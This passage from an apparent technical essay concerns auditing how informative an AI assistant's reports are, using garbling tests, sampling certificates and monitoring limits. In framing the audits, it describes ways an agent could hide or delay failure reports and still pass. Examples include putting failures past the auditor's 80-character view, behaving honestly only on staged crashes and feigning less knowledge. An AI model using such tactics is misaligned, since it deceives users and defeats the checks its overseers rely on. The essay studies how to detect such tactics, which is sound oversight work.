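One response is to give each day a weight. In *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, Renou and Venel (2024) study a person who faces the same decision every day and cares more about some days than others. They treat each day's weight as the probability that only that day's decision matters. The delaying assistant is then equivalent to a source that reports once, revealing the truth with probability equal to day 2's weight and otherwise revealing nothing. In their example, the two days have equal weight and the rival source is right only 7 times in 12, so every such person prefers the late but complete source.

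With equal weights on the two days, the test doesn't rank the delaying assistant against the baseline reporter, because different observers do better with different reporters. Someone guessing the state is right 75% of the time with the delaying assistant and 80% with the baseline, but the observer in the table averages 0.25 with the delaying assistant and 0.2 with the baseline. The delaying assistant passes if day 2 has at least 60% of the weight.

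An auditor who weights the days differently has to know the weights quite accurately. In a case adapted from Renou and Venel, one assistant reveals the truth about 1% of jobs on day 1 and about all the others on day 3. A second reveals it for 40% of jobs on day 2 and never reveals the rest. The first assistant is better if only day 1 matters. It is also better if all three days matter equally, because the observer then knows the truth 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the second. But with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the second assistant is better, by 17% to 15%. So an assistant can pass the test for a very impatient observer and a very patient one, yet fail it for an observer in between.

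Weights also let an agent offset late disclosure on some jobs with early disclosure on others. *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) proves that anyone who weights later days no more than earlier ones weakly prefers information that arrives at a random time to information that is certain to arrive at the average time. If the baseline always reports on day 2, an assistant could report on half of its jobs on day 1, withhold its reports on the other half until day 3, and still pass the test.

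### From each day to each step

A stricter version drops the weights and requires that, on every day, the baseline's history so far be a garbling of the agent's history so far. The delaying assistant fails this *day-by-day test* on day 1. Whitmeyer and Williams show that passing it is necessary and sufficient to protect every observer whose total payoff is a sum of separate daily payoffs. Renou and Venel show that passing it is equivalent to passing the weighted version under all possible weights.

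An assistant that passes the day-by-day test can still leave an observer worse off if waiting lowers the observer's payoff. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (Greenshtein, 1996) gave the original example, and the numbers here come from a later restatement. Suppose 80% of jobs succeed. The observer gains 1 from good output, loses 10 from bad output, and gets 0 by rerunning the job. The assistant has two independent checks, one right 75% of the time and the other two thirds of the time. It reports the result of one check each day, and waiting for the second report lowers the payoff by 0.1.

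In either order, the observer's best plan is to rerun the job at once if the first report is "error", wait if it is "ok", and use the output only if both reports are "ok". The final decisions are therefore identical. But the more accurate check returns "ok" on 65% of jobs, compared with 60% for the other, so the observer waits more often when the more accurate check comes first. Waiting lowers the payoff, so the observer gets 0.168 per job instead of 0.173. Yet the assistant that starts with the more accurate check is more informative on day 1 and equally informative on day 2.

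The copying argument fails here because of the order in which the observer must imitate the checks. On day 1, they can imitate the weaker check by adding noise to the better one. On day 2, they must imitate the better check in a way that fits the fake result they have already acted on. No method of doing this gives the right combination of results in both states.

Greenshtein's condition builds this restriction in. The agent passes the *step-by-step test* if there are garblings K₁, K₂, … such that, for every baseline history t₁, …, tₙ and every state θ,

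P₀(t₁, …, tₙ | θ) = Σ P(s₁, …, sₙ | θ) K₁(t₁ | s₁) K₂(t₂ | s₁, s₂, t₁) … Kₙ(tₙ | s₁, …, sₙ, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the agent's histories. Each day's imitation may use only what the agent has shown so far and what the observer has already imitated. Greenshtein proves that this is equivalent to protecting every observer in every sequential decision problem, including those where waiting costs something or an early choice restricts later ones.

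Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, call the condition "relatively impenetrable" and offer a simpler one for observers who may also have other sources of information. Under the simpler condition, the observer must know, on each day, either the state or everything they would have learned from the baseline by then.

This is a much stronger demand. Suppose a colleague can tell the observer whether the baseline's check malfunctioned. The observer can then work out the true result from the baseline's report. If the observer instead has a report from a separate check that is right 90% of the time, and the two checks err independently, the colleague's information adds nothing. This observer is therefore better off with the baseline, even though it is less accurate. An assistant can meet the demand by leaving the baseline's log in place, on the baseline's schedule,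 and adding to it.

The step-by-step test is easy to check when each signal estimates the same single number, such as the time until a job finishes, and the errors are normally distributed. The test then only requires that the observer's posterior variance is never higher than under the baseline. According to *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019), this also holds in continuous time, even if earlier results determine which signal comes next.

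### Observers who ask, switch or keep sampling

An observer's choices can affect what the agent discloses. Renou and Venel include such choices in the comparison and work out a case where two sources differ only in when they provide the same information. Suppose an assistant reveals the truth at most once, on day 1 or day 2, and asking may change the chance that it does so on day 2. With the two days weighted equally, the assistant passes only if its chance of revealing the truth on day 1 plus half its chance of doing so on day 2 is at least as high as the same sum for the baseline. This must hold whether or not the observer asks, so an assistant that volunteers more than the baseline but ignores questions can fail.

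Renou and Venel also consider an observer who may switch sources partway through. Suppose two reporters have identical tables, and each prints a word on day 1 and repeats it on day 2. If their mistakes are independent, someone who has heard the first reporter always has reason to switch to the second. In an audit, the first reporter could therefore, oddly, fail a comparison with one that is equally informative. Comparing sources from the start seems a better guide to whether the agent is withholding anything.

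Some observers can keep asking for reports until they are confident. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, show that this freedom can reverse the ranking of two information sources. Suppose a person must guess between two states using labels from either a crowd, whose labels are right 75% of the time, or a pool of experts, whose labels are blank 90% of the time and otherwise right 99.9% of the time. With exactly twenty labels, the person is wrong 0.9% of the time using the crowd and 6.1% using the experts. If the person can choose when to stop and uses twenty labels on average, the error rates fall to 0.0017% with the crowd and 0.0005% with the experts, because the person can respond to a run of blanks by requesting more labels.

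Li and Liu find that, apart from ties, one source is better than another for every such observer, given a large enough budget, exactly when it supplies more evidence per report on average for each true state against each alternative. They measure evidence by Kullback–Leibler divergence. By this measure, an observer needs about 3.7 reports from the suppressing reporter to replace one from the baseline if the job succeeded, and about 2.7 if it failed. As with the large-sample comparison, the reports' errors must be independent.

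### Computation

For a known policy, each of these tests is still a linear program. The step-by-step test adds linear conditions that keep each step of the garbling from depending on later signals. The difficulty is that the program grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the agent and the baseline each print one of two words a day, each has 1,024 possible histories after ten days, and the garbling has about a million entries. After twenty days it has about a trillion. A log of twenty lines with ten possible entries each has 10²⁰ possible histories.

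Finding the best policy that passes is harder than checking a given one. Compare two requirements that a developer might impose on an unknown policy P:

- *At most as informative as the baseline:* P = P₀K. The baseline's table P₀ is fixed, so the equations are linear in P and K.
- *At least as informative as the baseline:* P₀ = PK. This multiplies two unknown tables, so the equations are not linear.

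The policies that satisfy the "at most" requirement form a convex set. Those that satisfy the "at least" requirement generally do not, because randomly mixing the baseline reporter with a reversed one can produce reports that carry no information if the listener isn't told which reporter is in use. With two states and two words, the policies that satisfy the "at least" requirement form two separate regions, one around perfect honesty and the other around perfect reversal. A method that improves a policy in small steps without leaving these regions will stay in the one where it starts. This is convenient for a developer who starts from an honest agent, but the method can miss the best policy if that policy is in the other region.

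Publishing the garbling K in advance fixes it, which makes the "at least" requirement linear. But the agent then needs extra signals, such as "ok, verified", to have any choice of policy. These constraints are linear in the probabilities of whole histories. The problem is still nonlinear for a neural network that chooses one action at a time, because the probabilities of individual actions multiply along a history.

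The mixture problem also arises when a developer keeps updating an agent. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares people who know which source produced a signal with people who see only the signal. Suppose half of all reports come from a version of the assistant that always prints the true result, and half from a version that prints a random word. If each report carries a version number, the observer who loses 2 on bad output averages 0.25 per job. Without version numbers, each report has a 75% chance of being right, and the same observer averages 0.125.

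### Estimating the tables

An auditor usually has to estimate the agent's probabilities from jobs whose true state is known. Sampling error makes the exact test almost useless for an agent close to the baseline. Suppose the agent's table is identical to the baseline's, so it should pass. Its estimated probabilities will be slightly off, and only about a third of the possible directions of error lead into the passing region, so the agent fails about two times in three. A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes the errors smaller without making them more likely to fall in a passing direction.

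A test with a tolerance avoids this. It can also avoid estimating the probability of every history. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* restates the two-state ordering in terms of statistical tests: for every rule that guesses the state from the baseline's signals, some rule that uses the agent's signals must make neither kind of error more often. The baseline reporter is wrong after 20% of successes and 20% of failures. So an auditor only has to find one rule for reading the agent's history that is wrong at most 20% of the time in each state. A practical procedure could run as follows:

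1. Fix the states, the baseline, the day on which the observer must decide, and the tolerance.
2. Train a classifier to guess the state from the agent's history up to that day.
3. Count its errors on new jobs, separately for successes and failures.
4. Add a margin for sampling error and compare the result with the baseline's error rates.

Testing 738 new jobs in each state gives a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If the classifier is wrong on 17% of successes and 18% of failures, the auditor can conclude that the true error rates are at most 22% and 23%, so the agent's deficiency relative to the baseline is at most 0.03. A margin of 1 point requires about 18,500 jobs per state, but with the same observed error rates, the auditor could then conclude that the agent passes outright.

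This result would certify that an observer whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 can do at most 0.03 worse per job, on average, than with the baseline. The observer needs the classifier, which acts as a published translation, but doesn't need to know the agent's policy. Because the baseline reporter adds nothing after day 1, an agent that passes on day 1 also passes the step-by-step test. If the baseline reported every day, the test would need many more jobs and a classifier that imitates the baseline's whole sequence of words as they arrive.

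The certificate covers only jobs like those in the sample. If one job in a thousand crashes, an auditor would have to wait for about 738,000 jobs to see 738 crashes. Causing crashes on purpose is quicker, but an agent might recognize a staged crash and report it more honestly than a real one. An agent that hides failures when it sees some cue, on 1% of jobs, would also be well within a tolerance of 0.03. A classifier that does badly doesn't show that the agent fails, since a better classifier might find information the first one missed.

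### What the instruments can register

An auditor's recording software may also treat different signals as the same. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of AI evaluation from this limit. Each observer divides possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, and any conclusion it draws from its observations must be the same for every input in a group. An extra monitor therefore sharpens an evaluation only if it distinguishes two inputs that all the existing monitors confuse.

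The effect on the informativeness test depends on whether the auditor or the users see less. Suppose the auditor's software keeps only the first 80 characters of each log line, while users see the full line. The auditor then tests a garbling of what users see, so a pass is still valid. But if the auditor reads full lines and users see only the first 80 characters, the agent can pass while hiding every failure from users by putting it after the 80th character. The auditor should therefore run the test on what the user with the most limited view sees.

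Mahran also proves that tests of behaviour can show that a model distinguishes two inputs, but not that it can't distinguish them, because a model that has more information than its evaluator can answer as if it had less. A baseline of "honestly report whatever you know" therefore relies on the agent's cooperation, since no such test can establish how much the agent knows. The theory assumes that the same input always gets the same reply, so for an agent with memory the input has to include the whole history.

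Independent records help with this. Mahran shows that if the evaluator checks the channels against one another, a model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning, can hide only differences that do not show up in the channels it cannot influence. For the assistant, an independent channel could be a log that the machine writes and the assistant cannot edit.

### Has anyone trained an agent this way?

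Nobody appears to have trained an agent to meet the informativeness test, either for single reports or for whole histories. Zhang and colleagues used Blackwell's ordering to analyse how language models combine their answers, but did not impose it on any model's behaviour. Some training experiments pursue related goals.

Research on *legibility* trains agents to act so that an observer can infer their aims. In the "mirror agent" of Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, the agent carries a model of its observer with the same structure as its own decision-making. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action a value Q. The mirror agent instead uses

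Q + α log P(agent's true policy | action, situation),

where the probability is what the modelled observer would infer, and α sets how much legibility counts. The researchers trained agents to cross tunnels, each preferring floor cells of a different colour. A legible agent avoids the other agents' colours, even when crossing them would be convenient:

| α | Legibility score | Tunnels completed without a collision |
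|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

Achieving most of the gain in legibility reduced the success rate by four percentage points, and achieving the small remainder reduced it by eight more. In a separate study, a robot chose which of its planned actions to announce based on how informative each would be to the modelled observer. Human participants worked out its aim much sooner than when it announced the plan in order.

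One advantage of legibility over a test of complete histories is that it rewards the agent for being clear at every step. But it only scores how well one modelled observer can tell which of a few known policies the agent is following. A higher score doesn't mean that every observer benefits, and an agent whose aim is perfectly legible can still hide whether its job failed. If the agent's real aim is not among those the observer considers, the observer can only infer a wrong one.

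*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) imposes the opposite constraint, an upper limit on how much an agent's actions reveal about a protected fact. In one experiment, the limit reduced the information about that fact in the agent's whole course of action from about 0.45 to 0.35. In another, a strong penalty on the first step made the agent treat two protected groups identically at that step, even though this lowered its reward. Once the penalty no longer applied, the agent's next action revealed a lot about which group it was dealing with.
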